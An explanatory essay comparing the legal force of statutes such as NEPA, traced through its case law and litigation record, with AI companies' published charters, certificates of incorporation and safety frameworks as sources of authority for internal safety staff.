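# Statutory duties and company charters as sources of authority for internal safety staff

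## What gives internal safety staff authority

Internal safety staff are employees whose job is to find and report the harms that their organisation's work may cause. They include the biologists and engineers who assess the environmental effects of federal dams and roads, the lawyers who check security programmes for civil rights violations, and the researchers who test artificial intelligence (AI) models for dangerous abilities before release. Most of them advise someone else who makes the decision and who usually has a budget to keep or a launch to deliver. How much the staff can achieve therefore depends a good deal on their mandate, the text they cite as the source of their authority. This may be a statute (a law passed by a legislature), a president's order, a company's charter, a trust agreement or an internal policy.

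Suppose that an analyst named Joan works for a federal agency that plans to build a dam. The nearby towns and their representatives in Congress want the dam. Joan thinks it will destroy a fishery downstream, which the draft report barely mentions. She can cite the *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969*, last amended in July 2025. It requires the responsible official to include a "detailed statement" in any proposal for a major federal action that significantly affects the environment. This environmental impact statement must cover the reasonably foreseeable effects, the harms that the agency cannot avoid and a reasonable range of alternatives. The act doesn't let Joan stop the dam, but she can tell her manager that the draft leaves out something the law requires, and that a fishing association could sue over the omission.

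Suppose Joan now works at an AI company, where she has tested a new model and believes it gives too much help to people who want to break into computer networks. The company has announced a launch date, and large customers are waiting. She can cite the company's charter if it has published one. OpenAI, for example, wrote in its 2018 charter that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", and committed to avoid enabling uses of AI that harm humanity. She can also cite the company's safety framework, its published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. Her manager may well agree with her. If he does not, it is much harder to say who outside the company could take up her objection, or what they could ask a court to do.

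### Advising, deciding and compelling

Joan advises in both jobs. The power to decide belongs to whoever can approve or refuse the project, and an adviser has at most a right to be heard before that person acts. The distinction is less clear in practice. In *Allocating Power Within Agencies* (2011), Magill and Vermeule treat people as crucial to an agency's decisions if they formally make them, hold views that others must consider because of a law, rule or custom, or do work that inevitably feeds into the result. Vermeule returned to the point in the online legal journal Jotwell, when he reviewed a study of federal offices that promote a value at odds with their agency's main mission. Officers there can usually consult, advise or report to outsiders, and sometimes delay a decision, but they cannot overrule one.

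At OpenAI, the nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested a delay, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has criticised the company's restructuring. The committee's members are part-time directors. Someone in Joan's position can produce evidence for them, but it may not reach them.

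A mandate is enforceable if an outsider can make the organisation comply with it. It is persuasive if managers comply without being forced to, out of conviction, habit or worry about how a refusal would look. Whether a mandate is enforceable doesn't depend on whether the person who cites it can decide anything. At the agency, Joan has little power of her own, but her warning carries weight because somebody else can sue to enforce the text she cites.

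Magill and Vermeule describe how the prospect of a lawsuit changes arguments inside an agency. When courts accept any conceivable reason for a decision, political appointees can choose from a wide range of policies and ignore their scientists. Influence moves towards technical staff and lawyers when courts demand a reasoned connection between the facts and the choice and refuse to accept politics as a justification, because the appointees then need those staff to supply the connection. Magill and Vermeule offer this as a hypothesis, supported by anecdotes and insiders' testimony but little systematic evidence. They also acknowledge that appointees may present a political choice as a scientific finding and use their scientists as cover.

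A mandate only to persuade can still matter. Vermeule argues in Jotwell that agencies often neglect a value because nobody thinks of it, so one person whose job is to raise it may have a large effect. He concedes that such a person may be helpless against deliberate abuse. Bernstein and Rodríguez, in *The Accountable Bureaucrat*, interviewed officials from numerous agencies and concluded that everyday practices and working relationships support a kind of accountability that neither elections nor courts can achieve alone. But those officials all worked in government, subject to statutes and courts, so the interviews are a poor guide to how well persuasion works in a company whose promises are backed by neither.

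OpenAI now has two documents on much the same subject, one that is legally enforceable and one that staff can use only to persuade. The Preparedness Framework is a voluntary policy for deciding when a model is safe to release. In May 2026 the company published the Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and a European code of practice. OpenAI faces penalties under SB 53 if it breaks this second document. But Not For Private Gain found that the voluntary policy is broader. For instance, it covers models that OpenAI uses only internally, while the Frontier Governance Framework largely covers models deployed externally. An employee who objected to how colleagues were using an unreleased model would therefore probably have to rely on the voluntary policy, which carries no penalties.

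### Four questions about a mandate

A mandate's strength depends partly on what its text requires, who can enforce it, what remedy follows a breach, and who can amend or repeal it.

The wording comes first because it is hard to show that someone has broken a vague duty. In the environmental statute, Congress declared a policy of using "all practicable means" to let people and nature exist in productive harmony. Reasonable people could argue for years about whether a particular dam fits that policy, but a reader can check whether the detailed statement exists and covers the listed topics. Lawyers call this kind of requirement an action-forcing provision because it makes an agency take a definite, checkable step, so that the broad policy has some effect.

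Company texts vary in the same way. The most definite promise in OpenAI's published charter is to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Even for this promise, the company left the specifics to case-by-case agreements. A company can also weaken its wording over time. Gioino (2026) reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI removed all safety language from its mission statement when it restructured. An employee who cites the mission against an unsafe product must now first argue that such a product would not benefit all of humanity.

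Enforcement depends on standing, a person's or body's legal right to bring a case. Challenges to a federal agency usually go through judicial review, in which a court examines whether the agency has acted lawfully. The Administrative Procedure Act, which appears in the U.S. Code under *Judicial Review* (2019), makes this review available to a person who suffers a legal wrong because of an agency's action, or who is "adversely affected or aggrieved" by it within the meaning of a relevant statute.

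The authority of internal safety staff against a company depends largely on fiduciary duty, the legal obligation to act with care and loyalty for someone else's interests or for a set purpose. Directors of an ordinary company owe this duty to shareholders, who can sue them or vote them out. Directors of a nonprofit owe it to the charity's purposes, and typically only fellow directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce it, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (*Harvard Law Review*, 2025).

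AI companies have also used less common legal forms. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, although those affected people get no right to sue over the balance. A purpose trust serves a purpose rather than named beneficiaries. Because it has no beneficiary to enforce it, its founder must appoint someone to do so, or a court will. A charitable trust consists of assets that trustees must use for a charitable purpose, and state attorneys general do most of the enforcing. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, which set the terms on which he would not object to the company's restructuring, rests partly on this responsibility. None of these forms gives an employee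 standing merely because she found the harm.

The value of a right to sue depends on what the court can order. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can compel an agency to do what it has unlawfully failed to do, or "hold unlawful and set aside" what it has done. The court can also postpone an action during the case if necessary to prevent irreparable injury. These powers are substantial, but an agency that loses over a missing analysis can often write the analysis and approve the same project again. The fishing association may win a delay and a better account of the damage, but the dam may still be built. In the private cases, the possible remedies include court orders, civil penalties and the removal of directors. If a company breaks a published principle that isn't backed by law, the likely consequence is bad publicity or the loss of some staff.

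Finally, mandates differ in how easily the organisation, or somebody above it, can take them away. Only Congress can repeal a federal statute, but it can also weaken one gradually. The environmental statute, for example, now limits most impact statements to 150 pages. A president can replace an executive order without Congress. Magill and Vermeule trace the White House's review of the costs and benefits of regulations through successive presidents' orders, from Ronald Reagan's original to Barack Obama's repeal of George W. Bush's changes.

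A company can rewrite its published principles even faster. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), by OpenAI's chief executive, set out five principles in April 2026 that include neither the fiduciary duty to humanity nor the promise to assist a rival. Altman promised that the company would be transparent about when, how and why its operating principles change. That promise gives staff and the public notice of a change but no way to prevent it.

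### Two meanings of "charter"

People use the word "charter" for two different documents, and arguments about AI companies often switch between them. One is the certificate of incorporation, the legal document that creates a company and binds its directors. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, founders file it with the state. It must state the company's purposes, at least in general terms, and may define and limit the directors' powers. Open Casebook, a collection of law teaching texts, describes the certificate as contractual, with later shareholders buying their stock on the terms already in place. The other document is the published charter, a public statement of principles that a company need not file anywhere and that need not have any legal force.

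OpenAI has two kinds of charter. It filed its original *Certificate of Incorporation* (2015) in Delaware on 8 December 2015, more than two years before it published the OpenAI Charter. Its agreement with California uses "charter" for both kinds of document. In one paragraph, OpenAI's new public benefit corporation (PBC) commits to publishing the "OpenAI Charter". Another paragraph requires the nonprofit that controls the PBC to give the California Attorney General at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the mission set out in the "PBC Delaware charter", which is the PBC's certificate of incorporation.

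Only the certificate legally binds the directors. OpenAI's requires the PBC's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security issues. The promise to stop competing and assist a rival is in the published charter but not in the certificate. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) welcomed the company's renewed adoption of that promise, but pointed out that it would have to be in the certificate to bind the PBC legally. The charter's sentence about a fiduciary duty to humanity is easy to misread because it uses a legal term, but by itself it gives no member of the public a right to sue. OpenAI's agreement with California requires it to publish the charter, which is a weaker duty than having to keep each promise in it.

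If Joan worked at OpenAI, the certificate would usually be the better thing to cite, but it would not settle her case. Its safety clause applies to directors, and her manager is probably not one. She would also have to show that her objection concerned a "safety and security" issue. As of September 2026, OpenAI had not publicly explained how it interprets those words, according to Not For Private Gain.

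### Separating the employer from the text

Joan's two jobs differ in both employer and mandate. The agency is a public body and her mandate there comes from a statute, while the company is private and wrote her mandate itself. If her objection succeeds at the agency and fails at the company, either difference could be the reason. For example, career civil servants are harder to dismiss than most company employees, which might embolden Joan whatever the statute required. Telling the two explanations apart requires looking at public bodies that wrote their own mandates and at companies where a statute sets the mandate.

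| | Statute | Self-written text |
|---|---|---|
| Public host | Environmental analysts in federal agencies; the civil rights office at the Department of Homeland Security | Presidential orders on regulatory review; rules that an agency adopts for itself |
| Private host | Data protection officers in companies under European law; AI developers under California's SB 53 | Published principles at Google and OpenAI; certificates of incorporation; Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |

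Rules that a government agency writes for itself can be legally binding. Under the Accardi principle, named after a 1954 Supreme Court case, American courts strike down an agency's action if the agency has broken its own rules. Magill and Vermeule explain that this applies even to rules no statute required, provided the agency adopted them properly and has not since properly changed them. A company's published principles have no general equivalent. SB 53 creates a narrow one, because OpenAI wrote the Frontier Governance Framework itself and the statute penalizes the company for breaking it.

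Certificates and trusts are also hard to place in the grid, because founders choose most of the words and state law then makes them binding. They belong with the self-written texts because the people who run or own the company can usually change them, within limits set by the founders or a regulator. If those limits are tight, a certificate may be nearly as hard to change as a statute. OpenAI's PBC, for example, needs the nonprofit's consent to alter its mission, though the change may be much easier if the same few people sit on both boards.

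## The National Environmental Policy Act in court

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which Joan would cite against the dam, took effect on 1 January 1970. The law is short and doesn't say who can sue an agency that ignores it, or what a court should do if the agency loses, so judges have had to work out the answers. At first they made NEPA stronger than federal agencies had expected. Later rulings narrowed it, most recently a Supreme Court decision in May 2025.

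### A policy and the steps to carry it out

Section 101 lists six broad goals, such as preserving natural and historic resources and acting as a trustee for later generations. It contains the promise to use "all practicable means" to reach them, but only means "consistent with other essential considerations of national policy". An official who approved a destructive project could therefore nearly always argue that something else, such as cheap electricity, was also essential.

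Section 102(2) sets out agencies' duties, and its best-known clause requires the environmental impact statement. The original text required the statement to cover effects, unavoidable harms, alternatives, the trade-off between short-term uses and long-term productivity, and any irreversible commitment of resources. Before preparing it, the responsible official had to consult other agencies with relevant expertise or legal powers. The statement and those agencies' comments then had to be available to the public and "accompany the proposal" through the existing agency reviews. Another clause required agencies to study alternatives whenever a proposal involved an unresolved conflict over how to use resources.

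Lynton Caldwell, a political scientist at Indiana University who advised the Senate's interior committee, helped to devise this structure. He told a hearing in April 1969 that a declaration of policy needed an operational part, and suggested requiring agencies to evaluate the environmental effects of their own proposals. Senator Henry Jackson, the committee's chair and NEPA's main sponsor, took up the idea. He called the steps in section 102 "action-forcing" and warned that without them section 101 would contain only lofty declarations. Both men were thinking of agencies whose founding statutes required them to build or promote something. Such an agency could treat environmental damage as outside its responsibility, and Jackson wanted to make sure that none could still claim to have "no mandate" to consider it.

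NEPA does not expressly give anyone the right to sue. Courts generally hear challenges under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on judicial review (Waters 2026, *How Federal Courts Set the Scope of NEPA review*). The challenger usually argues that the agency acted arbitrarily or capriciously, roughly meaning that it failed to properly consider something it had to consider. That test leaves judges a lot of room to decide how closely to read an impact statement.

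### Calvert Cliffs

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was the kind of agency Jackson had in mind. It promoted nuclear power as well as licensing reactors, and it had long maintained that its licensing powers covered only radiation. If a reactor discharged hot water into a river and killed the fish, the AEC said it had no authority to act. A federal appeals court had accepted this argument in 1969.

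The AEC's own lawyers doubted that this position would survive NEPA, according to *Fallout over Radiation*, a history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the AEC's licensing work. In February 1970, assistant general counsel Howard Shapar told the commissioners that a court would probably require them to consider impact statements when they licensed reactors. In October, the staff offered four options and warned that the narrowest, which kept impact statements out of licensing hearings, was likely to lose in court. The commissioners preferred one that let parties raise environmental issues at hearings. But they feared delay above all, because the average review of a construction permit had grown from about 10 months in 1967 to 18 months in 1970. To reassure a colleague worried about plants already under construction, they lengthened the grace period before anyone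 could raise those issues.

The AEC issued its final rules in December 1970, and three environmental groups sued. The case took its name from two reactors that a Baltimore utility was building at Calvert Cliffs, on Chesapeake Bay. Two studies in Maryland had already concluded that the plant was unlikely to do serious damage to the bay. The groups argued that NEPA required the AEC to make its own assessment and that the rules let it avoid doing so. This argument did not require them to prove the studies wrong.

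The challengers won *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission* in July 1971 in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Writing for the court, Judge J. Skelly Wright found four defects in the commission's rules.

The boards that held a hearing on each reactor could ignore environmental issues unless an outside party or a member of staff raised them. The AEC had read "accompany" in the Act to mean that the impact statement only had to be in the file. Wright replied that this interpretation "makes a mockery of the Act", since the boards could leave the statement unopened. He also thought it unrealistic to expect that an outsider with enough money and information would always turn up to object.

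Another rule barred environmental issues other than radiation from any hearing announced before 4 March 1971, 14 months after NEPA took effect. The AEC said that it needed an orderly transition and that the country faced a power shortage. Wright accepted that an urgent need for electricity might justify a strict time limit in a particular case, but he rejected a blanket ban.

The AEC had also decided to rely on other agencies' standards. If a state certified that a reactor met its limits on water pollution, for example, the AEC would not assess that pollution itself. But a plant could meet the limits and still do considerable harm, and only the AEC was in a position to weigh this harm against the plant's benefits.

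The last defect affected plants like Calvert Cliffs, which had received construction permits before NEPA took effect. The AEC planned to collect environmental reports on them but would not consider any changes until the owner had finished building and applied for an operating licence. Wright pointed out that by then changes would be so expensive that the AEC would probably tolerate the damage.

All four conclusions followed from Wright's reading of NEPA. The act had made environmental protection part of every federal agency's mandate, so the AEC was "not only permitted, but compelled" to consider it. Wright held that section 101 left agencies discretion, and that a court could probably overturn a decision under it only if the agency's balance of costs and benefits was arbitrary or clearly gave the environment too little weight. But agencies had to follow section 102 "to the fullest extent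 possible". Cost, delay and administrative difficulty did not excuse them, although a clear conflict with another statute would. The *Landmark Decision on the National Environmental Policy Act* (1971), a legal summary from the following month, treated the ruling as a warning to all federal agencies.

Despite its strong language, the court only sent the rules back for the AEC to rewrite and urged it to consider temporary halts to construction, without ordering any. The AEC chose not to appeal. In November, according to an account from the time in the magazine Resources, it let work at Calvert Cliffs continue during the new environmental review because it expected little further damage and stopping would be very expensive. Both reactors eventually began operating.

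The ruling seems to have prolonged a halt in reactor licensing that was already under way, although it is often blamed for causing the halt. Davis (2019), in *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 5*, attributes a 17-month halt, ending in May 1972, to litigation and negotiation after the ruling. But the ruling came only ten months before May 1972. A 17-month halt would have begun around December 1970, when the AEC issued the rules that the court later rejected. In a report that Davis quotes, the AEC likewise said that at the beginning of 1972 it had issued no construction permit or full-power operating licence for about a year.

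It left the AEC, which had 65 applications pending for 97 reactors, with 60 environmental reviews to carry out. The AEC and engineering firms had expected such reviews to add two years to a project, but by 1973 the AEC reported that it had cut the average to less than ten months for construction permit applicants.

### The duty becomes procedural

Wright had left courts some power to overturn a decision that gave the environment too little weight, but the Supreme Court removed most of that power over the next two decades.

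In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), the Supreme Court reversed another D.C. Circuit decision against nuclear regulators. The lower court had faulted them partly for giving too little attention to energy conservation as an alternative to a new reactor. The Court acknowledged that NEPA set substantive goals for the country, but described the law's demands on agencies as "essentially procedural". The Court also told judges not to invent procedures beyond those in the statutes.

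*Strycker's Bay* (1980) concerned a plan for low-income housing in Manhattan. An appeals court thought the federal housing department should have given environmental concerns more weight than the delay that choosing another site would cause. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the department had considered the environmental consequences and courts could not require more than that.

*Methow Valley* (1989) is the starkest of the three cases. The Forest Service had approved a ski resort in Washington state that threatened a herd of mule deer. An appeals court required a complete plan for reducing the harm before the resort could go ahead. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that NEPA prohibits uninformed decisions but not unwise ones. The Forest Service had to discuss ways to reduce the harm but did not have to adopt any. The court added that the agency could lawfully have approved the resort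 even if the entire herd would be lost, as long as it had followed the required steps first.

So the agency could agree with everything Joan says about the fishery, publish it in the impact statement, and still build the dam.

A procedural duty can still be demanding. In the same years, the Supreme Court told judges to ensure that agencies had taken a "hard look" at environmental effects, and some lower courts scrutinized the agencies' work very closely. Mallett, in *Backdoor NEPA Proceduralization*, argues that the procedural cases encouraged this. Opponents of a project can't win by showing that it is a bad idea, so they search the paperwork for gaps. When a court finds one, cautious agencies fill the same gap in all their later statements, and the next opponents have to find a different one. The requirements keep growing, although none of them can stop a harmful project. On this account,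 developers who complain about the cost and environmentalists who call NEPA toothless both have a point.

### How often challengers sue and win

The best evidence on litigation before 2025 comes from Adelman and Glicksman's *Presidential and Judicial Politics in Environmental Litigation*, which covers 15 years of district and appeals court cases under presidents George W. Bush and Barack Obama. Challengers filed fewer than 100 lawsuits a year in the district courts, while agencies took many thousands of actions that might have had significant effects. About 99 percent of those actions received only a short review, either a categorical exclusion, which exempts a routine type of action, or an environmental assessment, which is usually much shorter than an impact statement.

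The risk of a lawsuit is much higher for the largest projects. Agencies completed fewer than 200 full impact statements a year, and about half of the lawsuits challenged one. If the yearly numbers of statements and lawsuits were both near their upper limits, there was about one suit for every four statements, though several groups may sue over the same project. Two-thirds of the cases were against five agencies that manage land or protect natural resources, and about half were in the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states. An analyst at the Forest Service could therefore point to a more credible threat of litigation than one at the Federal Highway Administration.

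Challengers' success depended on the president and the judges. In district courts, challengers were 2.8 times more likely to win under Bush than under Obama, and almost twice as likely to win before a judge appointed by a Democratic president. On appeal under Bush, they won 38 percent of cases before panels with a Democratic majority and 17 percent before panels with a Republican one. That gap essentially disappeared under Obama. Adelman and Glicksman conclude that judges enforce NEPA most strictly when the administration is least sympathetic to it, which is when outside enforcement matters most. But such enforcement depends on judges who are sympathetic to NEPA.

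*Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, by Danko, Hernandez and Wagner, covers only substantive NEPA decisions by the federal appeals courts. These courts issued 32 in 2025, compared with an average of 23 a year from 2006 to 2024. Of the 31 decisions scored, agencies won 22, lost 3 and had mixed results in 6. The Supreme Court has decided 18 NEPA cases in all, and agencies have won every one.

These rates don't show how often agencies obey the law, because opponents choose which projects to challenge and an agency that expects to lose may repair its analysis before anyone sues. When an agency does lose, the judge may cancel ("vacate") the approval or leave it in force while the agency corrects its analysis ("remand without vacatur"). The outcome of three of the 2025 appeals depended on this choice, and in all three the court left the agency's action in place. In one, the D.C. Circuit found errors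 in the review of gas projects in Texas but decided that they were not serious enough to justify disrupting the projects.

### Seven County

A case about a railway changed the law in 2025. A coalition of seven Utah counties wanted an 88-mile line to carry crude oil from the Uinta Basin to the national network, and from there to refineries on the Gulf Coast. The Surface Transportation Board, which licenses railways, wrote an impact statement and approved the line. In the statement, the board acknowledged that the railway would lead to more oil production and estimated the resulting greenhouse gas emissions, but it did not examine the effects of the extra drilling and refining in detail. Eagle County in Colorado and several environmental groups sued. The D.C. Circuit vacated the approval in 2023, reasoning that the board had to study those effects because it could have refused the railway on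 the basis of them.

The Supreme Court reversed this decision on 29 May 2025 by eight votes to none. Kranz and Perls (2025), in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, divide the ruling into two parts. Under the first, on scope, an agency must study the effects of the project it is reviewing, including pollution that drifts downwind or flows down a river, but it need not study separate projects that are distant in time or place, or that it has no power to regulate. Under the second, on judicial review, courts owe agencies "substantial deference" on how long and detailed a statement should be, which alternatives are feasible, and where one project ends and another begins.

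Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who wrote for five of the justices, called this a "course correction" for lower courts that had become too intrusive. The other three, led by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, agreed with the result for a narrower reason. They thought the board had no power to reject a railway because of the products it would carry, so studying the harm from those products could not have affected its decision. The law firm Fredrikson notes that Sotomayor thought the result followed "inexorably from our precedent".

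The ruling came a year after *Loper Bright*, in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes. The two decisions are compatible because judges now decide for themselves what NEPA means but still defer to agencies on choices that depend on facts and technical judgement, such as how far downstream to trace a pollutant. Bloomberg Government's *Environmentalists Push Reluctant Courts to Probe Permit Reviews* cites one environmental lawyer who calls this a loophole in *Loper Bright*.

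### The end of the council's regulations

Three months earlier, the government had removed much of the detail that challengers relied on. NEPA created the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), a small White House body, to oversee environmental policy. From 1978, CEQ issued regulations on how every agency was to carry out a review. For most of that time, they required agencies to consider cumulative impacts, the combined effects of a project and other past, present and foreseeable projects. This could matter a great deal to someone like Joan, whose dam might do modest harm to the fishery by itself but ruin it in combination with two dams upstream.

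These regulations had a weak legal basis. Courts had long deferred to them, but NEPA's text gives CEQ no power to make rules, as The Regulatory Review's *A Lack Of Coordination Threatens Environmental Policy* (2025) points out. CEQ's authority came from a presidential order, which President Trump rescinded in early 2025. CEQ could then withdraw all its NEPA regulations without a vote in Congress, and it published a notice doing so on 25 February.

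CEQ then advised agencies to write their own new procedures within a year. Kranz and Perls report that CEQ told agencies to drop the concept of cumulative impacts and to ask for public comment only when the law requires it. The Interior Department announced a procedure for some energy projects that allows 28 days for an impact statement, compared with the usual two years. The statute still requires the statement, but its required contents now depend much more on rules each agency writes for itself.

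### How courts have ruled since

Agencies have won most of the cases decided since the ruling. WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026) reviewed dozens of district and appeals court decisions and found that agencies prevailed in over 80 percent. Danko and colleagues counted only appeals and found that agencies won 92 percent of those decided in 2025 after the ruling. Their totals imply that agencies had won outright only 11 of the 19 appeals decided earlier that year. The two groups of appeals are small and involve different kinds of projects, so the ruling may not explain the whole difference.

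Judges have also applied Seven County widely. O'Connor, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *One Year After Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, found that courts have extended its principles from full impact statements to the shorter environmental assessments. WilmerHale found cases in which an agency had not explained why it left something out, and the court inferred an explanation and deferred to it. According to the American College of Environmental Lawyers (ACOEL), the D.C. Circuit, which had once demanded strict compliance from the AEC, wrote in a gas pipeline case that "the era of searching NEPA review is over", or at least should be. In July 2026, an appeals court rejected a claim that the NRC should have done more to evaluate the risks of ageing reactors and climate change, as Farah (2026) reported in *Appeals court backs NRC on climate, aging risks for nuclear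 plants*.

Agencies still lose when they skip a step or don't tell the public clearly what they intend to do. WilmerHale describes a Washington state case in which a judge vacated the Forest Service's analysis because the agency's maps and management plan were too vague for anyone to comment on properly. The Forest Service also lost a case in Alaska because it had defined a project's purpose so narrowly that only one outcome was possible. In September 2026, an appeals board inside the Interior Department suspended the approval of the first data center on federal land. According to Law360's *Interior Board Stays BLM Data Center Approval In Nevada*, the board thought officials had probably violated NEPA by relying on a review written for a solar power plant.

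The Supreme Court is now considering whether NEPA applies at all to decisions like the Air Force's plan to renew a permit to explode old munitions on Guam. A local nonprofit says the Air Force must first carry out an environmental review. The Air Force argued that the nonprofit could not sue yet because Guam's environmental agency had not approved the permit. Law360's *Justices Wary Of Prolonging Guam Ammo Disposal Suit* reports that the justices seemed reluctant to accept this argument at the October 2026 hearing.

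*Seven County* also weakened the remedy. The Supreme Court said that a flaw in an impact statement does not necessarily require a judge to cancel the approval, if the agency had enough information for an informed decision. WilmerHale reports that courts have since tended to leave approvals in force when the error was limited and cancellation would be very disruptive. The firm advises developers to start construction early, which strengthens the argument against cancellation. Wright warned of a similar problem in 1971, when he wrote that a review would achieve little once a reactor was nearly complete.

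### Two readings of the ruling

Supporters of *Seven County* see it as a return to what Congress wrote. The Cato Institute's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* argues that some lower courts had turned a purely procedural duty into a powerful tool for defeating infrastructure. Fred Wagner, a lawyer for the Utah coalition and a co-author of the 2025 figures, made a similar case in a panel discussion published as *The Future of NEPA Review* (Page, Pidot and colleagues, 2025). He cited estimates that impact statements took four to five years on average, and argued that the Supreme Court had to spell out what deference means because NEPA reviews had become so long and broad.

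Critics think a duty means little if the agency decides for itself whether it has complied. Kirti Datla of Earthjustice, who represented the environmental groups, told the same panel that the majority had never identified where the D.C. Circuit was too strict. Future judges therefore must defer, with little guidance on when an analysis is too thin. NEPA now refers to the "reasonably foreseeable" effects of a proposed action, and Datla also thought the majority had emphasised the proposed action while neglecting the words before it. Kranz and Perls object that the Supreme Court assumed, without giving evidence, that other agencies would study the drilling and refining when their turn came, and that many such projects may soon be exempt from review.

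The claim that lawsuits had got out of hand is only partly right. Adelman and Glicksman found few of them, and nearly all federal actions received a short review. But if Mallett is right, a few lawsuits can lengthen many documents, because agencies that nobody has sued still write with a judge in mind. This would explain why impact statements take years even though litigation is rare. It would also mean that if courts deferred more to agencies, agencies could shorten statements that would never have reached a court, and some of what they cut may be useful.

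NEPA's text supports the Supreme Court's view that the act doesn't dictate results, which was already settled law by 1989. But the text doesn't tell judges to defer to an agency about which effects to study, and "to the fullest extent possible" sounds closer to Wright's strict standard than to Kavanaugh's. *Seven County* did not overrule the cases that require a hard look, and an agency that writes no statement can still expect to lose. The decision most affects people who think an existing statement is inadequate, such as Joan, who complains that the draft for the dam barely mentions the fishery. If the final version contains two reasonable pages on the fish, a judge is now much less likely to require more.

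Congress could weaken enforcement further without changing the duty to write the statement. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have let developers pay a fee for a review that nobody could challenge in court. The Senate's version dropped the protection from lawsuits. Law360's *Permit Bill Speeds Up Project Fights With Appeals Court Push* reports that a 2026 Senate bill would send more challenges directly to the appeals courts to save time. Justin Pidot, who was CEQ's general counsel under President Biden, told the 2025 panel that Congress and the president could reshape NEPA far more radically than *Seven County*, which he said might be "more of a sideshow than the main event".

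## Environmental analysts inside federal construction and land agencies

Lawsuits under NEPA are rare, so if the law has changed many projects, it has mostly done so before anyone sued. Serge Taylor tried to explain how in *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984). He studied the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams, levees and harbours, and the Forest Service, which manages the national forests. In *The National Environmental Policy Act*, a review of the law's first 40 years, Mandelker called Taylor's book the most careful and comprehensive study of NEPA's influence on federal agencies. Like most later researchers, Taylor found a moderately positive effect.

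### Taylor's explanation

Congress could have rewritten every agency's mission or created a regulator with power over all of them. Taylor thought NEPA's sponsors lacked the political strength to change agencies' priorities this directly. *Legally Mediated Identity* (Espeland 1994) quotes his view that they tried to do it indirectly, by requiring "a different type of information" to enter into agencies' decisions.

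An agency that wants to build a dam has no obvious reason to act on information about fish. According to Mandelker's summary, Taylor thought that whether it did so depended on how much autonomy and influence its environmental analysts had, and on how the agency's internal pressures shaped its reaction to their findings. He also thought that internal and external pressure depended on each other.

Suppose Joan, an analyst at an agency planning a dam, finds that it would damage a fishery. If her manager can delete her pages on the fishery, the published statement will not reveal the damage, and a fishing association that can't afford its own survey may never learn of it. If Joan can publish her findings but nobody can sue, her manager can ignore them and build the dam as planned. The association relies on Joan for evidence, and she relies on its ability to sue to give her manager a reason to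 act on that evidence.

The legal duty reaches a project in four steps:

1. The agency has to produce impact statements, so it creates posts for people who can write them.
2. It fills the posts with biologists, planners and others whose training differs from that of the engineers or foresters already there.
3. These analysts see plans early and warn managers which omissions a court might object to.
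4. The manager changes the project, the statement or both before anyone sues.

In Legal Planet's *Can NEPA change agency decisionmaking?*, law professor Eric Biber explains why the second step could matter even without the third. An agency that builds dams may be full of civil engineers who give little weight to environmental damage. If it has to study fish, it must hire fisheries scientists, who probably care about fish and will raise that concern in meetings. Over time, they may change what their colleagues consider normal. Biber notes that one scholar found this happening at the Corps and the Forest Service, the two agencies in Taylor's study.

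Andrews (1976), in *NEPA in Practice*, found that agencies had recruited new expertise, particularly where outsiders pressed them hardest, but that many of their environmental offices contained large numbers of people from the traditional professions with new job titles. Most offices also stood outside the line of authority, so their staff could advise on a project but had no part in approving it.

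Agencies also differed in how close their analysts were to the decision. Andrews reported that the Interior Department treated the impact statement as a technical contribution, separate from the document in which officials weighed the environment against other considerations. The Forest Service claimed to combine the two, and it unofficially promoted using the draft statement to present options to the decision-maker.

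Not every specialist wanted influence over decisions. In *What Do Forest Service Employees Think About NEPA?* (2021), a contributor to a forest policy blog recalled that some colleagues resented writing dull documents when they could have been in the field, while others saw the work as a way to affect decisions or give an honest account of the trade-offs.

### The manager's calculation

When Joan warns her manager about a lawsuit, he has to decide how much to spend to avoid it. A simple estimate multiplies three quantities:

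expected cost = probability of a suit × probability of losing × cost of the delay

In this invented example, there is a 40 percent chance that the fishing association will sue, and a 50 percent chance that the agency will lose if it does. A loss would delay the dam by two years, at $15 million a year. The expected cost is 0.4 × 0.5 × $30 million, or $6 million. Joan proposes a fish passage and larger releases of water in summer, which would cost $4 million and leave the association with no reason to sue. The manager would save $2 million on average, whether or not he cared about the fish.

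Now suppose that courts become more deferential, as they have since *Seven County*, and the chance of losing falls to 10 percent. The expected cost is now 0.4 × 0.1 × $30 million, or $1.2 million. A manager who considers only the legal risk will not spend $4 million to avoid it. Joan's evidence is as good as before and the dam will do the same damage, but the expected legal cost she can warn about is a fifth of what it was. The association may also decide that a weak case isn't worth bringing, which would reduce the expected cost further.

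Even with stricter courts, the manager's duty is only procedural, so he could pay for a thorough survey of the fishery, which is cheaper than changing the dam. If the survey cost $500,000 and reduced his chance of losing in court from 50 to 10 percent, it would cut his expected cost by $4.8 million. The net saving would be $4.3 million, more than twice what he would save by changing the dam. Once he had the survey, the fish passage would cost more than it saved.

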